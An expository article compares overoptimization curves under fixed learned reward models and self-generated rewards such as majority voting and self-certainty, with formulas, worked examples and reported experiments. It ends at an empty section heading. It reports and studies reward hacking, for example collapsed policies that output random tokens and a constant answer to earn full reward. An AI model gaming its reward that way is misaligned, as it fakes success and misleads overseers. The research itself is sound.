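# Self-generated rewards and learned reward models: do their overoptimization curves match?

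## What are the two kinds of reward, and why compare them?

Overoptimization is the stretch of a reinforcement-learning run in which the score that training maximizes keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. In language models, researchers have measured it most carefully with learned reward models, which are networks that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. In 2025 several groups trained language models without such a network or reference answers. They based the reward on the model's own output, using either how well its sampled answers agreed or how confident its token probabilities were. These runs can also fail while the score rises. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), for example, reports runs on two small models in which a confidence score went up while accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero. The two kinds of failure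 look alike, but it is harder to tell whether the similarity goes deeper, because the two literatures use different scores, different axes and different measures of actual quality.

### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampler draws the next token from those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a distribution over all possible responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, called the policy and written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The initial policy, $\pi_0$, is the policy before the round of reinforcement learning.

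Training repeats one loop. The program samples several responses to each prompt in a batch, computes a reward for each response, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. "High" here means high for that prompt. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define the advantage $A(y)$ of a response as its reward minus the average reward of the policy's responses to the same prompt. The update then follows the gradient

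$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

A positive advantage raises a response's probability and a negative one lowers it. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, that prompt has no effect on the update. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The loop is the same wherever the reward comes from, so a researcher can swap one kind of reward for another without changing the rest of the program.

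Ideally, the reward would be the true objective, such as a correct answer or a response that serves the person who asked. This is rarely practical. In the usual setting of Shafayat and colleagues, with 16 prompts per step and 32 responses per prompt, a 600-step run produces about 307,000 responses to judge, and for some tasks nobody knows the right answer. Training therefore maximizes a proxy reward. Goodhart's law describes the risk: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy can closely match the true objective on the responses that the initial policy tends to write, but diverge from it on the responses that training makes common.

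### Fixed reward models

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt together with a judgment of which is better. They then train a network $r_\phi$ to give the better response the higher score. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) writes out the standard loss for one pair, with $y^w$ for the winning response and $y^l$ for the losing one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y^w) - r_\phi(x, y^l)\big),$$

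where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Under this model (the Bradley–Terry model) a gap of 0 between two scores means an even chance that the judge prefers either response, and a gap of 2 means a chance of about 88% for the higher-scoring one. Only the gap enters the loss. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

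After this stage the developers stop updating $\phi$ and optimize the policy against the fixed reward model. A given response to a given prompt now receives the same score at step 1 and at step 1,000. But as the policy changes, its responses drift away from those in the comparison data, so the reward model has to score different kinds of responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found early evidence that this causes problems. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained separate reward models on each, optimized policies against one and scored the same policies with the other. The two scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the held-out model giving the lower score. They did not consider the test conclusive, because reward models trained on two halves of one dataset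 may share mistakes.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and train another reward model, as Bai and colleagues later did, but the reward model stays fixed within each round.

### Self-generated rewards

Label-free training is reinforcement learning with a reward that uses no reference answers or human judgments. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides the rewards that come from the model itself into those that measure agreement among several responses and those that measure the model's confidence across a single response.

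The main agreement reward is the majority vote. Let $a(y)$ be the final answer in a response $y$, and let the policy produce $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to one prompt. The reward is

$$r(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y_i) = \hat{a}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \hat{a} = \text{the most frequent answer among } a(y_1), \dots, a(y_n).$$

The answer $\hat{a}$ is the pseudo-label, which plays the role that a reference answer has in supervised training. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, and Shafayat and colleagues arrived at this reward at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues point out that the rule is really a plurality rule rather than a majority rule, since the most frequent answer wins even with less than half of the votes.

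Suppose eight responses to one problem end in the answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9. The pseudo-label is the most frequent answer, 12. The five responses that agree with it earn 1 and the other three earn 0, for an average of 0.625. Subtracting that average gives advantages of +0.375 for each response with 12 and −0.625 for each of the others, so the update makes 12 more probable. If the correct answer is 12, all eight rewards match those from a reference answer. If it is 15, the five wrong responses gain probability, the two correct ones lose it, and only the response with 9 gets the correct reward. The average reward is 0.625 in both cases because it is the share of responses that agree with the most frequent answer.

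Confidence rewards skip the vote and look at the token probabilities. The one that Zhao and colleagues use, self-certainty, compares each next-token distribution with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability:

$$\text{self-certainty}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\,\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

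Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a position contributes 0 if each token has probability 0.25, about 0.43 if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and about 2.08 if they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The score rises without limit as the model concentrates on one token. Negative entropy, another confidence reward in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), also rises as the distribution narrows, but it reaches a maximum of 0 when one token holds all the probability.

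The case for such rewards is that models are often more confident when they are correct. Zhao and colleagues note that language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks, and that self-certainty had already worked for picking good responses out of several candidates. But neither the self-certainty formula nor the vote takes the right answer into account.

Both rewards are also policy-dependent, meaning that the reward for the same response can change when the policy changes. If training shifted the policy in the example until 15 was its most frequent answer, the reward for a response ending in 15 would go from 0 to 1, even though its text is the same. Self-certainty changes with every update, because it is computed from the policy's probabilities. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the score as computed "online from the current policy". A researcher can remove the dependence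 by scoring responses with a frozen copy of the initial model, as Zhao and colleagues did for comparison. The confidence score then behaves like a fixed reward model in this one respect.

### KL divergence and the distance d

Drawing a curve takes a horizontal axis. Training steps are the easiest choice, but the size of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch and the algorithm. The standard study of reward-model overoptimization, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead uses how far the trained policy has moved from the initial one. The underlying quantity is the KL divergence, whose general definition appears in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). For two policies and one prompt it reads

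$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence between the trained and initial policies is the average, over responses the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each response's probability. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is 0 when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. If training removes responses that together held half of the initial probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest the same, each remaining response becomes twice as probable and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the remaining responses held only a thousandth of the initial probability, the divergence would be about 6.9 nats.

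KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, at least for small changes. Take a policy with just two possible responses, each at 50%. Moving it to 55% and 45% gives a divergence of 0.0050 nats; moving it twice as far, to 60% and 40%, gives 0.0201, four times as much. The square root goes from 0.071 to 0.142 and so doubles along with the change itself. Gao and colleagues therefore define

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

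and write their formulas for the true score as functions of $d$. It is a distance only in a loose sense, since exchanging the two policies changes its value.

Bai and colleagues had already noticed that reward-model scores grew roughly linearly with this square root, and they offered an explanation. The initial policy hasn't been optimized for the reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum, and a small change in the policy should change the reward in proportion. The divergence grows with the square of that change, so reward should rise in proportion to $d$ while the policy stays near its starting point.

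Comparing $d$ across studies requires caution for two reasons. First, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimization across different methods, because some changes to a policy raise the divergence without changing the proxy or true score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and barely raise the divergence. Second, the units can differ. Shafayat and colleagues report average divergence per token, whereas Gao and colleagues measure it over whole responses. An average of 0.01 nats per token is about 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens, or a $d$ of roughly 3.2.

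### Gold reward and accuracy

The vertical axis should show the true objective, and this is where the two literatures differ most. Human judgments would be the natural standard for a reward model, but a smooth curve needs a great many of them, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labeled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and scored the policies optimized against those proxies. Its score is called the gold reward, and it counts as the truth by definition within the experiment. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, they shifted the gold scores so that the initial policy averages 0, and scaled them to unit variance. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting average. The scale has no lower bound, so a policy's score can fall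 back to 0 and below. As they acknowledge, the setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

Label-free experiments mostly use problems with known answers, which the researchers withhold from training and use only for evaluation. The true objective in these experiments is accuracy, the share of sampled answers that match the reference answer. Shafayat and colleagues sample 32 responses per problem on three sets of competition problems that the model did not train on, and average the results. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1 and has a natural zero, but its starting value depends on the test. Zuo and colleagues report that one 7-billion-parameter model starts at 12.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and at 46.7% on MATH-500, a set of generally easier problems. Accuracy is closer than a larger network's score to what a user of a mathematics model wants,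 although a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning still counts in full.

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations and accuracy in percentage points, and there is no way to convert one into the other. The curves can therefore be compared only on features that don't depend on the units, such as whether there is a single peak, how far into training it comes, and how the decline proceeds after it. The tasks differ too, since the gold-reward curves come from general instructions, while the evidence on self-generated rewards comes mostly from models of up to 8 billion parameters working on mathematics, code and science questions.

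### What the comparison has to answer

The comparison is useful in practice if what we know about one kind of reward applies to the other. Gao and colleagues could use their fitted formulas to predict the peak gold reward for reward models of different sizes. If accuracy under a self-generated reward followed a curve of the same shape, developers might forecast its peak in a similar way and stop optimizing before accuracy falls, with few or no labels.

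Even if the two overoptimization curves had the same shape, that would not show that they have the same cause. A reward model can fail because it has to score responses unlike any in its comparison data, and training it on more comparisons makes it more robust. A majority vote can fail because the policy keeps giving the same wrong answer, and adding comparisons isn't an option because majority voting doesn't use any.

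That leaves the effect of letting the reward change during training, on which researchers have drawn opposite lessons. Zhao and colleagues argue that a confidence reward that changes along with the policy prevents the exploitation they saw with a frozen scorer. A report by He and colleagues describes a rise and then a fall in every self-generated reward they tested, all of which changed with the policy. A changing reward may be harder to exploit because its errors don't stay the same long enough for the policy to learn them. But it may also leave no fixed standard, so that a mistake that spreads through the policy's samples shifts the reward in favor of that mistake.

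## What do the reward-model curves show?

Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changes with $d$ when the policy is optimized against a fixed reward model. Gold reward rose to a single peak, then fell. They fitted one short formula to the results for reinforcement learning and another to the results for picking the best of several samples. Other researchers have since found a similar rise and fall in different settings, but few have tested the formulas.

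### The gold-reward experiment

All the models in the experiment belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The policy, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. It also wrote the responses for the 100,000 comparisons that the gold model labeled. Gao and colleagues trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 to check how well the proxies predicted the gold model's choices. They dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance.

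They then optimized against each proxy by two methods. One was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that restrains how much the policy changes at each update. Developers commonly add a penalty for KL divergence from the initial policy, but Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all but one group of runs. The other method, best-of-n sampling, involves no training at all. The program draws $n$ responses from the initial policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger $n$ makes the selection stricter, and they converted $n$ into a KL divergence with the formula

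$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 nats for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest value they tried.

One prompt in the paper's appendix was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score on a single prompt therefore fluctuates as $n$ grows, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

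### The two formulas

For best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. A larger $\alpha$ makes the curve rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ bends it down sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike those in its training data.

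The best-of-n formula was chosen using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the rest of the curve well when the experiment was extended to $n = 60{,}000$. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. It was fitted to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, but the same runs had already been used to choose the formula.

The slope of the reinforcement-learning formula, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0, so the formula can't be right at the very start of training. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ keeps the slope finite there, but Gao and colleagues found that this version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, and the best fits had small values of $\gamma$. This formula is the same as the best-of-n formula when $\gamma = 1$, and it approaches the reinforcement-learning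 formula as $\gamma$ shrinks towards 0, provided $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjusted as $\gamma$ changes.

Neither formula fit the proxy scores well. The scores look almost linear in $d$, but a linear fit to the best-of-n scores did poorly, and the fits for both methods underestimated the proxy score at high KL divergence. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the gold reward more reliably than the score that training was maximizing.

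### Where the peak falls

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d^*) = \beta d^{*2}.$$

For reinforcement learning, setting $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$ to zero gives $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and therefore

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

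Now measure distance as a multiple of the peak distance, $x = d/d^*$, and gold reward as a share of its peak value. Both constants cancel:

$$\frac{R_{\mathrm{bon}}}{R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d^*)} = x(2 - x), \qquad \frac{R_{\mathrm{RL}}}{R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*)} = x(1 - \ln x).$$

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n gold reward, as a share of the peak | Reinforcement-learning gold reward, as a share of the peak |
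|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 2.72 | −1.95 | 0 |

The best-of-n curve is a symmetric parabola, and gold reward returns to its starting value at $2d^*$, twice the peak distance. The reinforcement-learning curve rises quickly and falls slowly, returning to its starting value at $e \cdot d^*$, or about 2.72 times the peak distance. KL divergence is the square of $d$, so at these points it is 4 and about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond them, both formulas fall without limit.

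In a reinforcement-learning run with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ (values invented for illustration), the gold reward peaks at about 1.8 standard deviations above the start, where $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It falls back to its starting level at $d = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$, or about 148 nats. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so stopping 20% short of $d^*$ or 20% beyond it loses only about 2% of the peak gain, compared with 4% for best-of-n sampling.

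Comparing the rescaled curves is also a stricter test than checking for a peak alone, because almost any measure that improves and then worsens has a peak, whatever the cause. If two runs both follow the reinforcement-learning formula, their curves must coincide everywhere once each curve's distances are divided by its peak distance and its heights by its peak height.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In the reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use one $\alpha$ for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as parameter count grew. Because $d^*$ depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a modest drop in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. In the illustration above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 would move the peak from 20 to about 41 nats and raise the gold reward there from 1.8 to about 2.2. For best-of-n sampling, both constants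 changed smoothly with size.

More comparison data also helped, though the constants followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size had little effect on when the gold score peaked, though a more capable policy might have been expected to find a reward model's weaknesses sooner and peak earlier. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimizing each against proxy reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and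 gold scores. They caution that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, with which training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus a coefficient $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the initial policy. At a given KL divergence, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score but not a higher gold score. The run only settled at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as if training had been stopped early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

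Gold reward peaked and then fell at a far higher KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak. These results are why the researchers warn against comparing methods by KL divergence.

### What theory says about the curves

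The best-of-n formula for KL divergence is part of the problem with the axis. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, each with probability 0.5. Best-of-n sampling can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact when every response has a different reward and the rewards vary continuously. Long, varied responses come closer to meeting this condition than short ones, so the error in the best-of-n axis may differ from prompt to prompt.

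Theory also helps explain why the reward being optimized tends to rise in proportion to $d$. Mroueh proves that if the reward's tails under the initial policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the reward. This limit is linear in $d$ and applies to every training algorithm.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, go further and calculate the gain exactly for the policy that best trades reward $r$ against a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$. This policy multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so that

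$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda} - \log Z,$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling constant for the prompt. Averaging both sides over responses from the trained policy, then over responses from the initial policy, and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \lambda\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

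This result, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues present as a disproof of the square-root law, shows that the law isn't universal. But the law still holds in an important case. If rewards under the initial policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is $\sigma^2/\lambda$ and the KL divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$, so the gain is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,d$, which is linear in $d$. With other reward distributions, the gain is not linear in $d$.

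These results concern the reward that the policy is optimizing. For the fall in gold reward, another formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues is more useful. If the policy optimizes a proxy $r$, the change in any other score $g$, such as the gold reward, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right).$$

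The covariance is positive when responses that gain probability tend to have above-average gold reward. When $\lambda$ is large, the weights are nearly even, and a proxy that is broadly right increases gold reward. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the weight concentrates on the few responses with the highest proxy scores. If those have below-average gold reward, the covariance turns negative and gold reward falls below its starting value, even if the proxy ranks ordinary responses well. The formula uses only samples from the initial policy, so a researcher with their proxy and gold scores could in principle estimate the whole curve before training, though the extreme responses that matter most at small $\lambda$ are also the rarest in a sample.

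Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with this theoretical optimum on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n sampling came close to the highest reward possible at its KL divergence. PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization fell well short. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence for the same effect.

This efficiency helps only while the proxy is reliable. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, studied a softer version of best-of-n sampling that picks one of the $n$ responses at random, favoring those with higher scores. This method reduced overoptimization, especially when the proxy was poor.

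### How much gain the comparison data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and assume that a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that

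$$\text{gain in gold reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ part is the square-root limit again. The $M$ part comes from counting the responses in the data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ of them. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one outside the data gives an average reward in expectation. A policy can at most find the best of roughly $2pM$ relevant responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of the limit.

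Under this law, the gain grows very slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with $\log(pM)$, or about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. Their analysis assumes that the policy uses its KL budget efficiently, so PPO would probably need a larger one to reach the same gain.

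Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of ten dataset sizes, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a fit based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A fit based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from $\sqrt{\log M}$. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted significantly better than $\log M$. The evidence is therefore strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. The experiments only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, and Aouad and colleagues name policy training as a next step.

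Their law supplements the earlier one but doesn't replace it. As $K$ increases, the limit rises and then levels off, whereas the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment falls. A step in the proof helps explain the difference. The proxy in their construction gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparison data. With this proxy, expected gold reward equals expected proxy reward under any policy that relies on the same data, so raising one can't lower the other. Limited data alone would then produce a plateau. A fall requires a reward model that overrates some of the responses optimization favors, and the bound has no term for that error.

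### Tests in other settings

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that don't use reinforcement learning. A direct alignment algorithm skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best known of these algorithms, and two related ones, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward they used the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

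Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under loose constraints, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The formula $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, did about as well. The data thus support using $d$ as the axis, but they don't establish whether win rates decline slowly after the peak, as in the first formula, or more steeply, as in the quadratic in $d$. Neither formula could hold far beyond the peak, because both eventually fall below zero and a win rate can't.

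Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point under the same constraints and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model was less affected. The two results may be compatible, because in direct alignment the policy's own probabilities act as an implicit reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are more robust.

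That explanation doesn't cover a more recent result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories, using separate language models as judges. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories per prompt, a judge chose one, and DPO updated the policy using that choice. A fixed 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. When the policy and the training judge had 4 billion parameters each, and the judge reasoned before its verdict, the ratings diverged in the familiar way. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502.

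With reasoning judges of this size, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies were still near their best at the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. Gao and colleagues had expected this pattern but did not find it. However, they located the peak by KL divergence rather than by training step, and a larger policy might cover more distance per step, although in their own runs it covered less. The pattern also depends on the judge, since larger policies reached higher gold ratings and showed no comparable early decline when judges gave a verdict without reasoning first.

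The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings the policies trained with them reached a lower peak gold score. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimization. The result from Raychev and colleagues suggests that accuracy on fixed comparisons poorly predicts how well a judge holds up. However, their two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a check with a different judge model was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues offer no new test of the formulas, because the surviving KL records had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways they could not fully reconstruct.

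## What happens to accuracy as self-generated rewards rise?

When a model generates its own reward, its accuracy on held-out problems often rises at first, sometimes as fast as it does with reference answers. Later, accuracy tends to fall while the reward stays high or keeps rising. Accuracy peaked after 30 training steps in some runs, one run lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed, and others ended without a decline. Most of these studies plot accuracy against training steps rather than KL divergence, so their curves can't be compared directly with those of Gao and colleagues.

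### Majority voting on 17,398 problems

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extra training on mathematical text, on 17,398 problems from the DAPO dataset. The majority vote supplied the rewards. On the held-out competition sets, accuracy at first kept up with a run that used reference answers. It peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, then fell in what they describe as a sudden and complete collapse. The average reward and the KL divergence both jumped.

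After the collapse, the policy wrote random tokens followed by the same final answer, such as 1, for every problem. Such a policy earns the full reward on every prompt because its answers always match, but it is right only on problems that happen to have that answer.

Repeated exposure to the same problems did not cause the fall in accuracy. At 16 prompts per step, one pass through the data takes about 1,090 steps, so the policy had seen about half of the problems or fewer when accuracy peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on the different held-out sets, so the fall was not specific to one test. The training data did matter, since the collapse came earlier on DAPO than on MATH, and majority voting initially matched training on reference answers on the easier problems of MATH and on older AIME problems.

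Shafayat and colleagues also found that the vote improved as accuracy rose. A more accurate policy produces more accurate pseudo-labels, which reward correct answers more reliably. This helps explain how a run without labels can keep pace with a run that has them. But Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, point to earlier findings that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as rewards from true answers. Some of the early gain could therefore come from reinforcement learning itself, whatever the reward measures, which makes the gain weaker evidence for the vote.

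### Five rewards on one small model

He et al. trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same collection of problems and tracked both the size and the quality of the reward. Label accuracy is the share of problems on which the pseudo-label matches the reference answer. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the same reward as they would if graded against the reference answer. Actor entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are ("actor" is another name for the policy). With a vocabulary of four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 nats when all four are equally likely and 0.17 nats when one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

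Label accuracy and reward accuracy can differ a great deal. In the earlier example, with five responses ending in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, reward accuracy is 1/8 if the correct answer is 15. If the correct answer is 7, which no response reached, the pseudo-label is just as wrong, but three of the eight rewards are right, because 15, 15 and 9 all deserve their zeros. In general, when the majority answer is wrong, a share $m$ of the responses gives it and a share $c$ gives the correct answer,

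$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - m - c.$$

On a hard problem with scattered answers, the share $m$ of responses that match the pseudo-label is small, and most responses correctly receive zero reward. As training brings the responses into agreement on the wrong answer, $m$ approaches 1 and reward accuracy approaches 0. Reward accuracy can therefore fall without any pseudo-label changing, because more responses repeat the same error.

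He et al. tested the policies on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on the 2023 AMC, a related competition, with 32 responses per problem. Training on majority-vote rewards matched or beat training on reference answers early on. After that, the average reward kept rising while reward accuracy and held-out accuracy both declined. Actor entropy also fell faster than with reference answers.

They then tried to prevent the collapse by varying four settings across five rewards: the sampling temperature (which controls how random the responses are), the mini-batch size (how much of a batch goes into each parameter update), the strength of a KL penalty, and the number of responses per prompt. Mini-batch size and the number of responses greatly affected when accuracy fell, but it eventually fell under nearly every setting. A run combining the most helpful settings still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or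 roughly four passes through the data.

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable under such rewards and that its timing depends more on the starting model than on the settings. The tuning results don't establish inevitability, because collapse occurred in "nearly all" settings rather than all of them, and the runs used one small model and one collection of problems. The results do make it unlikely that earlier collapses were due only to poorly chosen settings.

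Those 1,000 steps also involved far more training than the 400 to 600 steps of Shafayat and colleagues. Four passes through some 17,000 problems in 1,000 steps is about 70 prompts per step, compared with 16 in Shafayat and colleagues' runs. The larger model's accuracy therefore peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 prompts, while the smaller model lasted for about 70,000 in its most stable run. This comparison is still rough, because a training program can make one or several parameter updates from each batch.

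### How the failure depends on the reward

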